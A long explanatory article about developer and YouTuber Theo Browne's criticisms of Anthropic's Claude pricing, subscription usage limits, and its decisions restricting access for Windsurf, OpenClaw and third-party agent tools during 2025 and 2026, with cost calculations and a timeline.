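# Theo Browne's criticisms of Anthropic's pricing, usage limits and access decisions

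## Who is Theo Browne, and how does he depend on Anthropic?

Theo Browne is a software developer in San Francisco who runs a small software company and a YouTube channel about programming, Theo - t3.gg. Since 2025 he has talked a great deal about Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. He rates Claude highly for writing code, but he objects, often and loudly, to what Anthropic charges for it, how much paying customers can use it, and which other companies' products may offer it. These decisions affect his finances and work because his company buys access to Claude, he pays for a personal subscription, and his products compete with Anthropic's apps.

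### From Twitch to T3

Browne spent five years as an engineer at Twitch, the live-streaming site, where he worked on the chat system. He left to build a tool that brought guests' video into a live stream. Half of the top streamers used it, but revenue peaked at $8,000 a month, according to *Theo Browne on Ping Labs, building creator tools after Twitch* (2025), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with him. His company, Ping Labs, went through the startup programme Y Combinator in winter 2022. AI Engineer's conference biography, *Theo Browne*, credits him with the T3 Stack, a toolkit for building web applications, and UploadThing, a file-upload service from 2023. His later products share the "T3" name, and the company now goes by T3 Tools.

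He started the YouTube channel to understand the creators he was selling to, and it did better than the product. It had more than 492,000 subscribers by spring 2026, according to Implicit Labs' *Theo Browne*, an unofficial profile. Browne says in a 2026 Indie Hackers interview, *Theo Browne on how he's bringing in over $1M/yr*, that programming videos on YouTube catered to beginners, so he aimed his at experienced engineers. He films live on Twitch, with more than 2,000 people watching and arguing back. Many of them probably pay for the same coding tools he does, which helps explain why he can spend a whole video on a complaint about a usage limit.

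T3 Chat, the product that brings in the money, is a chat app in which one subscription covers models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others. The company buys access to those models and resells it. Browne began building the app after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December 2024 with a web app he thought was poor. He had a first version in five days, according to Coconote's *Rapid AI Chat App Development* (2025), a set of machine-written notes on his development diary. Future Tools' *T3 Chat* (2026), a directory entry from August, lists the paid plan at $8 a month. Browne told Indie Hackers that T3 Chat reached seven-digit annual recurring revenue (at least $1 million) in 2025. Ayush, a co-founder of the company that handles T3 Chat's billing, reported "several 10s of thousands" of subscribers in *Consumer psychology is important in AI pricing (feat. T3 chat)* (2026).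 That fits with Browne's figure, since 20,000 people paying $8 a month would bring in about $1.9 million a year.

T3 Code is newer and earns no money. It is a free, open-source program for managing coding agents, which are AI systems that read, write and run code on a user's machine. According to the short software profile *t3code*, it launched in March 2026 for OpenAI's agent Codex, with support for Anthropic's agent still in development. It had more than 60,000 users by the time of the Indie Hackers interview. In *A deep dive into T3 Code*, Copes counts ten built-in agents in the November 2026 version, of which only Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are on by default.

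### Two ways of paying for Claude

Most of Browne's quarrels with Anthropic turn on a difference between two prices for the same models.

Other companies' software sends requests to Claude through the API, or application programming interface. Anthropic bills API use by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word or part of one, and charges less for text sent to the model than for text it generates. In August 2025, Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, listed Claude Sonnet 4 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens.

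Those small prices add up when an agent is working. An agent works in many small steps, and at each step it sends the model the conversation so far, including any files it has opened. At the Sonnet 4 rates, a step with 100,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens would cost 33 cents, and fifty such steps would cost $16.50. Discounts for text that the model has recently processed can lower this total considerably, but every step still adds to it.

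A subscription plan charges a flat monthly fee instead of billing by usage. Anthropic's *What is the Pro plan* lists Pro at $20, not including API use, and its *What is the Max plan?* lists Max at $100. A $200 plan was called Max 20x until Anthropic renamed it Ultra at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026).

Usage limits cap how much subscribers can use Claude in a five-hour window or in a week. Verified Ultra accounts now have only the weekly limit. Someone who hits a limit can wait for it to reset or buy usage credits, which Anthropic sells at standard API rates, according to its *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*. A heavy subscriber can therefore go from paying a flat price to paying by use partway through an afternoon's work.

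The flat fee can buy far more use than the same money would buy through the API. The subsidy ratio is the API price of everything a subscriber can use in a month, divided by the subscription fee. A $20 plan that allowed $100 of use at API prices would have a ratio of five. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, call AI subscriptions in general "highly subsidized" and treat them as a way of winning customers. The API price is not Anthropic's own cost, so a high ratio doesn't prove that Anthropic loses that much on a subscriber. But every request uses compute (the chips and data-centre capacity needed to train and run models), and the fee stays the same however much a subscriber uses.

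The gap matters most to programmers in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, which all the paid individual plans include. Strictly speaking, Claude Code is a harness, the software around a model that gives it files to read, commands to run and a way to ask for permission. Anthropic also publishes the Agent SDK, a software kit that lets other programs run the agent behind Claude Code.

The kit allows programmatic use, in which a script or another program sends the requests instead of a person typing into Anthropic's interface. A script can run all night, so a flat fee is much easier to sustain when the customer is a person who takes breaks. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* states that the advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage" of Claude Code and the Agent SDK.

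A third-party tool is any product not made by Anthropic that people use to access Claude. Examples include T3 Code, the coding editors Windsurf and Cursor, and OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine. Some companies that make these tools buy Claude capacity directly from Anthropic, which is known as first-party access, and others get it through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google. A company with first-party access depends on Anthropic's willingness to keep selling to it.

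### Customer, subscriber and competitor

Browne deals with both prices because his two AI products access Claude in different ways. When a T3 Chat customer, who pays a flat $8, sends a message to Claude, Browne's company pays for the tokens. T3 Code has no model access of its own. As Copes explains, it starts the Claude Code that the user has already installed and signed in to, then translates the output into a common display. The user's Claude plan covers the work, so Browne's company pays Anthropic nothing for it.

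Anthropic's rules treat the two arrangements differently. On its legal page, Anthropic tells developers of products to use API keys and bars them from offering Claude sign-in inside their own apps or sending requests through their users' plans. It lets a user sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code that runs on someone else's platform. T3 Chat therefore buys Claude the way Anthropic recommends, while T3 Code depends on how Anthropic chooses to treat subscribers who work through other people's software.

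He is also a subscriber. In an April 2026 video attacking Claude Code, he mentioned that he was still paying for the $200 plan.

Browne also competes with Anthropic. T3 Chat is an alternative to Anthropic's Claude app, and Browne told Indie Hackers he believes it pushed both OpenAI and Anthropic to improve their products. In the README of T3 Code, the source code's introductory file, his team lists Claude Desktop among the products that inspired them and adds that "none met our bar". The two companies compete over which app programmers work in all day, but a programmer who runs Claude Code inside T3 Code on a Claude plan still pays Anthropic.

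### How T3 Chat rationed Claude

T3 Chat has the same basic problem as Anthropic's subscriptions, because each customer pays a fixed price but the cost of serving them varies enormously. In 2025 it restricted Claude more than almost any other model it offered. The paid plan gave each subscriber 1,500 standard messages a month and a separate allowance of 100 premium credits for Claude, according to *T3 Pro Plan Context Window Size*, a support thread whose list of models dates it to about spring 2025. According to an official reply relayed in the same thread, T3 Chat limited Claude to 32,000 tokens, while most models could take as much text as they were built for, such as 128,000 tokens for GPT-4o and a million for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

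The cap limited how much the company could lose on heavy users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest Claude model in that list, had the same API price as Sonnet 4 and could accept 200,000 tokens. A message of 32,000 tokens cost just under 10 cents to send, so a subscriber who sent 100 of them in a month cost the company $9.60, before counting Claude's replies, against a fee of $8. Without the cap, the same 100 messages could have cost $60. Most people send far less than that, and the plan relied on it.

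A few customers ran up high costs. Ayush describes people who dropped many files of code into the chat, or kept very long conversations going with expensive models, at several dollars a time. In a May 2026 video, Browne said the worst cases cost more than $200 a month each on the $8 plan, according to YouTube Summaries' *Copilot's $40 plan loophole* (2026), a machine-written digest. It also says he blamed about $500,000 of T3 Chat's costs on Repomix, a tool that packs an entire codebase into one file for pasting. Neither figure is in his own words. Ayush doesn't divide the costs by model company, so Claude's share is unknown. The cap of 32,000 tokens is better evidence of how expensive Claude was for T3 Chat than any total.

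By February 2026 T3 Chat had replaced message counts with credits based on what each request costs. Users get an allowance that refills every four hours and a monthly reserve for busier days, and there is a $50 tier for heavy users. The design resembles Claude Code's. Browne has therefore had to set usage limits of his own, and he knows from his company's finances how a small group of very heavy users can undermine a flat price.

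### Who pays him

Browne's content business depends on sponsors. He told Indie Hackers that he makes about $8,000 a month from Twitter advertising, $9,000 from YouTube advertising and memberships, and $4,000 from Twitch. His payroll is more than $80,000 a month, so sponsors have to bring in roughly $59,000 a month to cover wages alone. He mentions no income from paid courses.

Some of Browne's backers sell AI tools to programmers. *Become a sponsor to Theo Browne*, his page on the code-hosting site GitHub, listed CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, as a current sponsor in a November 2024 copy. It listed StackBlitz, which makes an AI app builder, as a past sponsor. Both contributed through GitHub, but these contributions don't establish who paid for any particular video about Anthropic.

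His investments are harder to assess. TBPN Digest says he has invested in more than 100 companies from Y Combinator. With a portfolio that size, in those years, it would be surprising if none of the companies bought Claude or competed with it, but the count doesn't show which ones do or how much he owns. He has also occasionally received free products. The machine-written digest of his May 2026 video says that his $40-a-month plan for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant owned by Microsoft, was complimentary. The free plan doesn't seem to have made him much more favorable to Microsoft, since he used it to run up thousands of dollars in costs for the company.

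In "Claude Code is unusable now", a video that the unofficial summary site Theo's Takes (2026) dates to 6 April 2026, Browne said, "Anthropic obviously doesn't pay me. I pay them a lot of money." He said the same of Anthropic's competitors. He told viewers that the only company paying him that day was the video's sponsor, Clerk, which sells login and billing components to software developers.

No evidence contradicts any of that, and it rules out the crudest suspicion, that a rival laboratory hired him, but it doesn't cover his products. T3 Chat would make more on every message if Anthropic lowered its API prices. T3 Code is more useful when subscribers can use their Claude plans with it, although it has no revenue and also works with Codex, so a ban would lose him users before it lost him money. A channel with half a million subscribers also benefits from a continuing dispute with a famous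 company, though he opened the April video by saying he hadn't wanted to make it and had polled his audience first. These interests don't make his complaints false, but they are a reason to check his figures against someone else's, particularly where the remedy he wants would help T3 Tools.

### Main events

- June 2025: Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's first-party access to Claude.
- 28 July 2025: Anthropic announced weekly usage limits for Pro and Max, in a message quoted by Willison (2025).
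- 2 April 2026: Browne published a video about a mistaken Anthropic copyright notice that took down his copy of Claude Code's public repository.
- 3 April 2026: Browne published a video on Anthropic's cuts to Claude Code limits at peak hours.
- Early April 2026: Anthropic stopped letting subscribers run OpenClaw and similar agents on their plans' ordinary limits.
- 6 April 2026: Browne published "Claude Code is unusable now".
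- May 2026: Anthropic announced a fixed monthly credit for programmatic use, as reported in VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions*.
- 15 June 2026: Anthropic paused that change, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, and left such use under the ordinary subscription limits.
- 7 October 2026: Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans.
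- 30 October 2026: EconoTimes reported the new plan names and the end of the five-hour limit for verified Ultra accounts.

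## What does he object to in Anthropic's usage limits and prices?

Browne largely accepts that Anthropic had to reduce what subscribers get for a flat fee. He is mostly angry that it tightened limits before announcing the change and left employees to break the news from their own accounts. He also objects that nobody outside the company can work out what a plan includes. His complaints on record date from 2026, but some of the limits he criticizes date from summer 2025.

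### The weekly limits of 2025

In mid-July 2025 some people on the $200 Max plan began hitting their usage limit much sooner than usual, though Anthropic had announced no change. Users complained that Claude Code locked them out after a handful of requests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic appears to tighten the usage limits for Claude code*, and Anthropic told reporters only that it was working on slow response times. SiliconANGLE's *Claude users experienced unannounced usage limit reductions* (2025) counted more than half a dozen service disruptions in the same week. Because the five-hour limit already rose and fell with demand, subscribers had no good way to tell a deliberate cut from temporary strain on the servers.

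Anthropic did announce the next change, emailing subscribers on 28 July that a weekly limit would apply from 28 August, on top of the five-hour one. In the email, *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, Anthropic estimated that the change would affect less than 5% of users. It said it was adding the limit because people were sharing accounts, reselling access, and running Claude around the clock in the background. In a post that Willison quotes, it added that one user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan".

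Anthropic expressed the new limits as hours of use. Sawers (2025), in *Why Claude Code is capping power users*, lists them by plan:

| Plan | Monthly fee | Sonnet 4, hours per week | Opus 4, hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | 40–80 | none |
| Max 5x | $100 | 140–280 | 15–35 |
| Max 20x | $200 | 240–480 | 24–40 |

The $200 plan cost twice as much as the $100 plan but provided only about 1.7 times as many hours of Sonnet 4 and, at the top of the range, barely more Opus 4. Pro was the best deal for Sonnet alone. At the bottom of each plan's range, it provided two hours a week per dollar of monthly fee, compared with 1.4 on the $100 plan and 1.2 on the $200 plan. The amount of usage in an "hour" varied, though. Anthropic warned that people with large codebases, or running several copies of Claude Code at once, would reach the limit sooner.

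In "Seriously, Anthropic??", a video from about late April 2026, Browne complained that Anthropic had added weekly limits to the five-hour ones with no clear formula for how the two interact, according to *Anthropic's hostile-to-developer pattern*, an unofficial summary. A subscriber can start a new five-hour window and find the week's allowance already gone, and can't calculate in advance how many full windows fit into a week.

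According to YouTube Summaries, Browne said in his video of 19 May 2026 that the usage limits on both Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are vague, and that neither company documents token counts or announces changes to the limits.

### The peak-hour cuts

On 26 March 2026 Thariq, an Anthropic employee, announced on Twitter that five-hour limits would run out faster on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time. Those hours cover the working morning on the US East Coast and much of the afternoon in Europe. The weekly limit stayed the same, so subscribers who could move their work to the evening lost nothing. Anthropic expected the change to affect 7% of users, according to Rentier Digital's *Your AI Coding Tool Is Not Electricity*.

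Browne published a video about Anthropic's cut to peak-hour limits on 3 April and took the company's side on the substance. *Anthropic's Claude Code Limits*, a machine-written summary that includes quotations, sets out his reasoning. Anthropic has a fixed stock of chips, and its researchers need them to train models, its product teams to build features, and its customers to get answers. API customers pay more when they use more, while a subscriber pays $200 whether they use nothing or run Claude all day. If there aren't enough chips at nine in the morning, Anthropic loses least by slowing subscribers down. Chips idle in the late afternoon can't help with the morning rush, so it made some sense to lower the peak-hour limits and leave the weekly total alone.

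He blamed Anthropic for getting into that position, saying it had bought compute less aggressively than OpenAI. According to the summary, the wait for new capacity is 18 to 36 months.

He sharply criticized how subscribers found out about the tighter limits. Some hit them the day before the post announcing them. The post went up at 12:45 p.m. Pacific, after that day's peak hours had ended, and he complained that it was "only on Twitter" and "not even from an official Anthropic account". Anthropic put no notice on the Claude website or in Claude Code, although it had used its official channels earlier in March when it temporarily doubled limits outside peak hours.

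A chip shortage can explain why limits fall, but it's hard to excuse the lack of warning, since showing a line of text in Claude Code a day ahead takes practically no compute.

His comparison with OpenAI is weaker. According to Theo's Takes, he said OpenAI handles the same pressure better because it communicates openly, often resets its users' limits, and charges half price for work that can wait and double for priority. Those prices are for API customers, so a similar scheme wouldn't have helped anyone on a $200 Claude plan. Megalaa and colleagues also put the value of Anthropic's subscriptions at more than five times that of OpenAI's, so OpenAI's better communication came with a less generous plan.

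By mid-April the complaint about candour had spread well beyond him. Fortune (2026) reported accusations that Anthropic hadn't been open about changes to how Claude worked, and judged them especially threatening because the company had built its brand on being more transparent than its rivals.

### How large was the subsidy?

In the 3 April video, Browne said that a $200 subscriber could use up to $5,000 of compute a month, which he called "a 25x subsidization that is crazy".

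He credited the figure to competitors' analysis. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute* traces it to a Forbes report about Cursor, which makes a coding editor. Cursor's internal analysis had put the maximum at $2,000 in 2025, 10 times the subscription price. The newer figure of $5,000 came from a separate person who had seen analyses of Anthropic's spending patterns. Cursor sells access to Claude and competes with Claude Code, so it knows the API prices well but has a motive to make its rival's plans look artificially cheap.

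One subscriber's account gives the older figure some independent support. In July 2025, in a discussion of Anthropic's email on the forum Hacker News, the subscriber reported about $1,800 of use at API prices so far that month on a $200 plan, a ratio of 9. This person worked with Claude about five hours a day, four days a week, and never ran more than one copy. For the user with "tens of thousands" in usage, the ratio was at least 100 if the phrase means $20,000 or more.

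These ratios show Anthropic's break-even point, but not its actual losses. Anthropic loses money on a subscriber who uses the full $5,000 if serving those tokens costs more than 4% of the API price. At 10%, the subscriber would cost $500 to serve and Anthropic would lose $300 a month. Most subscribers use far less than the maximum. According to *Anthropic's Claude Code Bans Kill Its Utility*, a summary of Browne's 6 April video, he explains the generous allowance by saying that average users don't use it up, while heavy users become attached to the product and persuade other people to subscribe.

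He doesn't think customers are entitled to this. In the 19 May video he defended GitHub's decision to end a similar bargain on Copilot, and told viewers they shouldn't get more than $40 of model use for $40. Yet five days earlier he had objected to Anthropic's plan for a separate credit for programmatic use, worth exactly the subscription fee at API prices. He cancelled his Claude plan over it, according to YouTube Summaries' *Anthropic chokes Agent SDK usage* (2026). The difference, for him, was that Anthropic planned to reserve the much larger allowance for people using its own interface.

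### Claude Code disappears from the Pro plan

On the afternoon of 21 April 2026, Anthropic changed its pricing pages to show Claude Code only in the Max plans. For a new customer, the cheapest plan with Claude Code would have gone from $20 a month to $100. Zitron (2026) reported in *Anthropic (Briefly) Removes Claude Code From $20-A-Month "Pro" Subscription Plan* that Anthropic also briefly edited its support documents, so that instructions for "your Pro or Max plan" mentioned only Max.

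Anthropic didn't announce the change. After screenshots spread, its head of growth, Amol Avasare, posted that it was a small test on about 2% of new signups and didn't affect existing subscribers. Willison (2026), in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, didn't believe the 2% figure, because everyone he had talked to was seeing the new page. Anthropic restored the old page within hours. Avasare said that changing the public pages had been a mistake, so Willison guessed that the test itself was still running. About two weeks later, Gergely reported in *The Pulse* that a developer had lost access to Claude Code only days after subscribing to Pro.

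Browne responded, "Seriously, Anthropic??" According to a summary of his response, he complained that Anthropic had cut Pro users' access without warning and backed down only after an outcry. If Avasare is right, that overstates the damage, since people who already had Pro kept Claude Code. But Anthropic had again let customers discover a change themselves and then explained it through an employee's account, less than four weeks after the peak-hours post.

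Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on Codex at OpenAI, took the opportunity to promise that it would stay on the free and $20 plans. "We have the compute and efficient models to support it," he wrote.

According to the summary, Browne also thought that a compute shortage was behind the whole pattern, including the earlier Windsurf cutoff, and that Anthropic was using product changes to hide it.

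### The compute shortage and the SpaceX lease

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, more or less confirmed the shortage on 6 May 2026. Gergely reports that Amodei told the company's developer conference that "we originally planned for 10x growth" and that revenue and usage had instead grown about 80 times.

YouTube Summaries' *Anthropic is leasing SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercluster* (2026), which covers Browne's video from the following day, gives the 80 as an annualised rate for the first quarter. If so, usage roughly tripled in three months, while Anthropic had planned for it to grow by a factor of about 1.8, so by the end of March it would have faced about two-thirds more demand than it had prepared for. That is a serious shortage, but much smaller than "80 times" suggests.

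The same day, Anthropic announced that it would lease all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Amodei said on stage that the purpose was to raise limits for Pro and Max subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the company doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits, ended the peak-hour reduction for Pro and Max, which had lasted about six weeks, and considerably raised API rate limits for its Opus models.

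Browne took all this as support for his view that Anthropic had been trying to free up capacity, not to get more money from subscribers. He also noted that the higher five-hour limit helped people who work in short bursts, but anyone who used Claude heavily every day would see little improvement because the weekly limit hadn't changed. Six days after his video, on 13 May, Anthropic temporarily raised the weekly limit by 50% (*Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026).

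### The limits after the summer

When Anthropic announced the fourth extension of the offer on 18 August, it said it hoped to make the increase permanent but warned that capacity might be tight in the coming weeks, according to Vonk (2026) in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*.

On 29 August Anthropic announced that it would keep half of the increase permanently, setting the weekly limit at 25% above the old standard from 14 September. Subscribers would therefore go from 150% of the old standard over the summer to 125%, a cut of 17%. Anthropic gave both percentages in the same thread, as paddo (2026) points out in *The Raise That Is a Cut*, but it put the raise first. Reece (2026) had to read the announcement a few times before concluding that it was "actually bad news".

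This was still an improvement by the standard Browne had set in April, since Anthropic announced it from its own developer account sixteen days ahead. His complaint about the formula remained, because Anthropic had announced a percentage of a quantity it didn't state. Subscribers can type a command in Claude Code to see how much of their limit they have used, which helps with planning but doesn't tell them how many tokens they bought.

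From 14 September 2026, subscribers' standard weekly limit in Claude Code was a quarter higher than before May, and their five-hour limit was twice as high. The most expensive models can have tighter limits. In July, Anthropic let subscribers use only half of their weekly limit on Claude Fable 5, then its new top model. Willison (2026) gives compute constraints as the original reason.

### What Claude costs through the API

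Browne's actions on API prices in 2025 are better documented than his statements. T3 Chat rationed Claude more tightly than most other models, and price was much of the reason. In August 2025, Willison listed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, well below Sonnet 4's prices.

The table shows the cost of one job of 2 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens on several models, without caching. It assumes that the job consists of many short requests, since some models have higher rates for long prompts. The 2026 prices come from Willison.

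| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | $1.25 | $10 | $3.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | $3 | $15 | $7.50 |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | $15 | $75 | $37.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | $5 | $25 | $12.50 |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | $10 | $50 | $25.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | $4 | $20 | $10.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | $8 | $40 | $20.00 |
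| GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | $8 | $40 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (2026) | $2 | $10 | $5.00 |

Opus 4 was the extreme case, costing more than ten times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company charging $8 a month could hardly let its users run it freely. Anthropic cut the price of Opus by two-thirds with version 4.5 in November 2025, which removed most of that problem. Fable 5 then launched at twice the price of Opus 4.5. Fable 5.2 is a fifth cheaper than Fable 5, so Anthropic's top model now costs the same per token as OpenAI's. OpenAI's cheaper Sol is still half the price of Opus 5.5.

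Anthropic also met one of Browne's smaller requests. In May he said subscribers should get a modest budget for experimenting with the API. Since October 2026, people on the $100, $200 and $500 plans have received credits, equal to their monthly fee, that they can spend on ordinary API calls.

The cost of a task depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price per token. This has sometimes favoured Anthropic. Tunguz reports that Opus 4.5 cost 67% more per token than Sonnet but used 76% fewer tokens to reach the same result, so a $1 task on Sonnet cost 40 cents on Opus.

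More recent figures are less favorable to Anthropic. In October 2026 Willison reproduced a chart of what the independent tester Artificial Analysis paid to run its benchmark on each model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the versions before those in the table, had the same price per token, but the run cost $13,129 on Fable and $5,324 on Astra. Opus 5.5 cost $8,708, even though its price per token was less than half of Astra's. A developer who switched from Astra to Opus 5.5 for its lower price per token could therefore have ended up with a larger bill.

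## Why does he object to Anthropic's decisions about who may use Claude?

Browne accuses Anthropic of withholding Claude to hold back competitors. He traces this to June 2025, when Anthropic cut most of the Claude capacity it sold to Windsurf, a coding editor that OpenAI was trying to buy. In 2026 Anthropic's rules affected his own software, and he also accused the company of bad faith. He said it had encouraged developers to build on its Agent SDK and then planned to make the software they built far more expensive to use.

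### Windsurf loses Claude and gets it back

In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was in exclusive talks to buy Windsurf for up to $3 billion, according to VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition, makers of Devin*. Early in June, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic cut nearly all of Windsurf's first-party capacity for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the two versions of 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf said it had some capacity from other providers but not enough to meet demand, in its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now on the site of its later owner, Cognition.

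Paying customers kept the Claude 3 models, though Windsurf warned them of short-term capacity problems. Free and trial users lost direct access and had to supply their own API key, which meant paying Anthropic by the token. Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access* called this a big barrier for those users. A personal key was also the only way to use the newer Claude Sonnet 4 in Windsurf. Windsurf offered Gemini 2.5 Pro as a substitute and cut its price by a quarter.

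Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, gave two reasons at a TechCrunch conference that week. He said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also said that compute was scarce and that Anthropic wanted to keep it for customers who would stay. VentureBeat reports that he named Cursor, a competing editor, as one such customer.

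Before Kaplan spoke, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, had already written on X that "we wanted to pay them for the full capacity", according to The American Bazaar. But lack of payment wasn't one of Kaplan's reasons. If chips are scarce, other customers can't use the capacity sold to Windsurf, whatever Windsurf pays. *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (van Klinken, 2025) contains a better objection. Anthropic had acted on a sale that hadn't happened, and as far as anyone outside knew, Windsurf was still an independent company.

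OpenAI's exclusivity period expired without it buying Windsurf, and on 11 July Google confirmed that it had hired Mohan and other senior staff in a $2.4 billion deal. The following Monday Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, agreed to buy the rest of the company. Windsurf's interim chief executive announced that "we're friends with Anthropic again", and by 16 July every paying user had first-party access to Sonnet 4. In TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025), Windsurf's head of product said this access had been users' "#1 request and frustration", though usage hadn't dropped significantly in the meantime.

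Of Kaplan's two reasons for the cutoff, the prospect of OpenAI owning Windsurf was probably the decisive one, though scarce compute may have made the cutoff easier to justify. Anthropic found capacity for Windsurf within days of OpenAI dropping out, even though compute doesn't seem to have been any more plentiful in mid-July, when subscribers on Anthropic's $200 plan began hitting their limits unexpectedly early.

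### Browne's theory about coding sessions

Browne's documented criticism of the Windsurf cutoff dates from spring 2026, when he could connect it to newer grievances. In "Seriously, Anthropic??" he cited it as an early case of recurring behaviour that looked anti-competitive, according to *Anthropic's hostile-to-developer pattern*. On 7 May he argued that Anthropic's motive is to keep the records of Claude's coding sessions away from competitors, who could train on them.

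YouTube Summaries describes the method he had in mind. For example, a programmer might ask a model for a login page, then tell it to use the company's existing button design. A lab can add that correction to the original request and train a model to produce the corrected page on the first attempt. With enough sessions, the model learns to finish jobs that used to take several rounds of corrections.

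A coding editor is a good place to collect such sessions because its users work with many companies' models in it. Browne thinks Cursor has the best such data anywhere. In his theory, a lab that bought an editor would also get a record of how Claude works and where programmers had to correct it. He gives the same explanation for a second ban, in January 2026, when Anthropic cut off developers at Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, who had been using Claude through Cursor.

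This is Browne's inference, and Kaplan gave no such reason. The Decoder had made a similar guess in June 2025, so the inference isn't far-fetched. But if Anthropic was trying to protect session data, the cutoff worked badly. People with their own API keys kept using Claude in Windsurf, as did paying customers whose requests went through other providers, and Windsurf could presumably have recorded those sessions.

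Gergely notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly refuse to let other AI labs use their models. This custom is a simpler explanation for both bans. Fear of losing training data may be part of the reason for the custom, but Anthropic would have had a motive to refuse OpenAI and xAI even without that fear.

### The restrictions on OpenClaw

OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, and many people left it running day and night on a Claude plan. *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), a Chinese report by 凤凰网科技, describes Anthropic's response. The company changed a server setting, which stopped OpenClaw and several outside coding tools from working with Claude plans. In mid-February it revised its terms to limit plan sign-in to Claude Code and the Claude app. On 4 April it barred third-party agents from plans altogether, citing "outsized strain" on its infrastructure. By one estimate,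 more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running at the time.

Subscribers could still use such tools if they paid extra at API prices. To soften the change, Anthropic offered them a one-time credit that they could claim between 3 and 17 April and spend in third-party products, according to its *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans* (2026).

The strain is easy to believe. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* contrasts a person, who might send dozens or hundreds of prompts in a day, with a coding agent that can generate thousands of requests. A plan's usage limit applies to both, but an agent that runs around the clock can reach it every week.

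Browne objected mainly to how Anthropic identified OpenClaw. In "Claude Code is unusable now" he added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with a request) describing an assistant running inside OpenClaw, then asked Claude a trivial question on his $200 plan. He got an error. Theo's Takes reports that he considered it a serious breach of trust for Anthropic to decide what a customer pays from the text of a prompt.

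He was right that the method was crude. A filter triggered by a name treats a one-line question the same as a night of continuous work, but Anthropic's stated problem was the amount of use, which it already measures for every subscriber.

### The separate credit for programmatic use

In mid-May Anthropic announced a broader rule, starting 15 June. People typing into Claude Code or the Claude app would keep the usual limits, but programmatic use would draw on a separate monthly credit equal to the price of the plan: $20 for Pro, and $100 or $200 for the two Max plans. According to The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use*, the credit would cover scripts, automated jobs on GitHub and any outside app that uses the Agent SDK. Anthropic would deduct this use from the credit at full API prices, and unused credit would expire each month. Subscribers who ran out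 could pay API prices or wait for the next month's credit.

This was an improvement on April for OpenClaw users, because their plan would again include some use. T3 Code's users stood to lose, because their work had until then counted against the plan's ordinary, much larger allowance.

Browne said the new rule would have cut the usage available to a subscriber in T3 Code by a factor of 25 to 40, according to YouTube Summaries. The lower figure matches the subsidy ratio he had quoted in April, $5,000 of use for $200, because the rule would have left the subscriber with only $200 worth. A 40-fold cut would require an old allowance of $8,000. The summary includes no calculation for that figure, but it does include the phrase "a 40× cut disguised as a monthly bonus", apparently from Matt Pocock, who teaches a paid course on Claude Code and had spent months asking Anthropic to clarify its rules.

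Both figures assume someone who uses everything the plan allows. The Hacker News subscriber who reported $1,800 of use in part of a month would have faced a ninefold cut if all of it had gone through T3 Code. Someone who did $150 of work a month in T3 Code would have lost nothing and would still have had their full ordinary allowance to use in Claude Code.

Browne had a stronger case against how Anthropic defined programmatic use. T3 Code operates Claude Code through the Agent SDK, so Anthropic would have classed everything done in it as programmatic, and an Anthropic employee, Lydia Hallie, named it as one of the affected tools. A programmer typing requests one at a time into T3 Code would have used up the small credit, but not if they had typed the same requests into Claude Code. The usual argument for charging separately for automated use, that software doesn't take breaks, doesn't apply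 to a person who merely prefers a different interface. Zed, which makes another code editor, told its users to expect the same treatment.

He also felt misled. He said Anthropic had spent five months telling developers that the Agent SDK was the approved way to build on Claude Code. He ended the video by calling any statement from an Anthropic employee "a lie on a timer".

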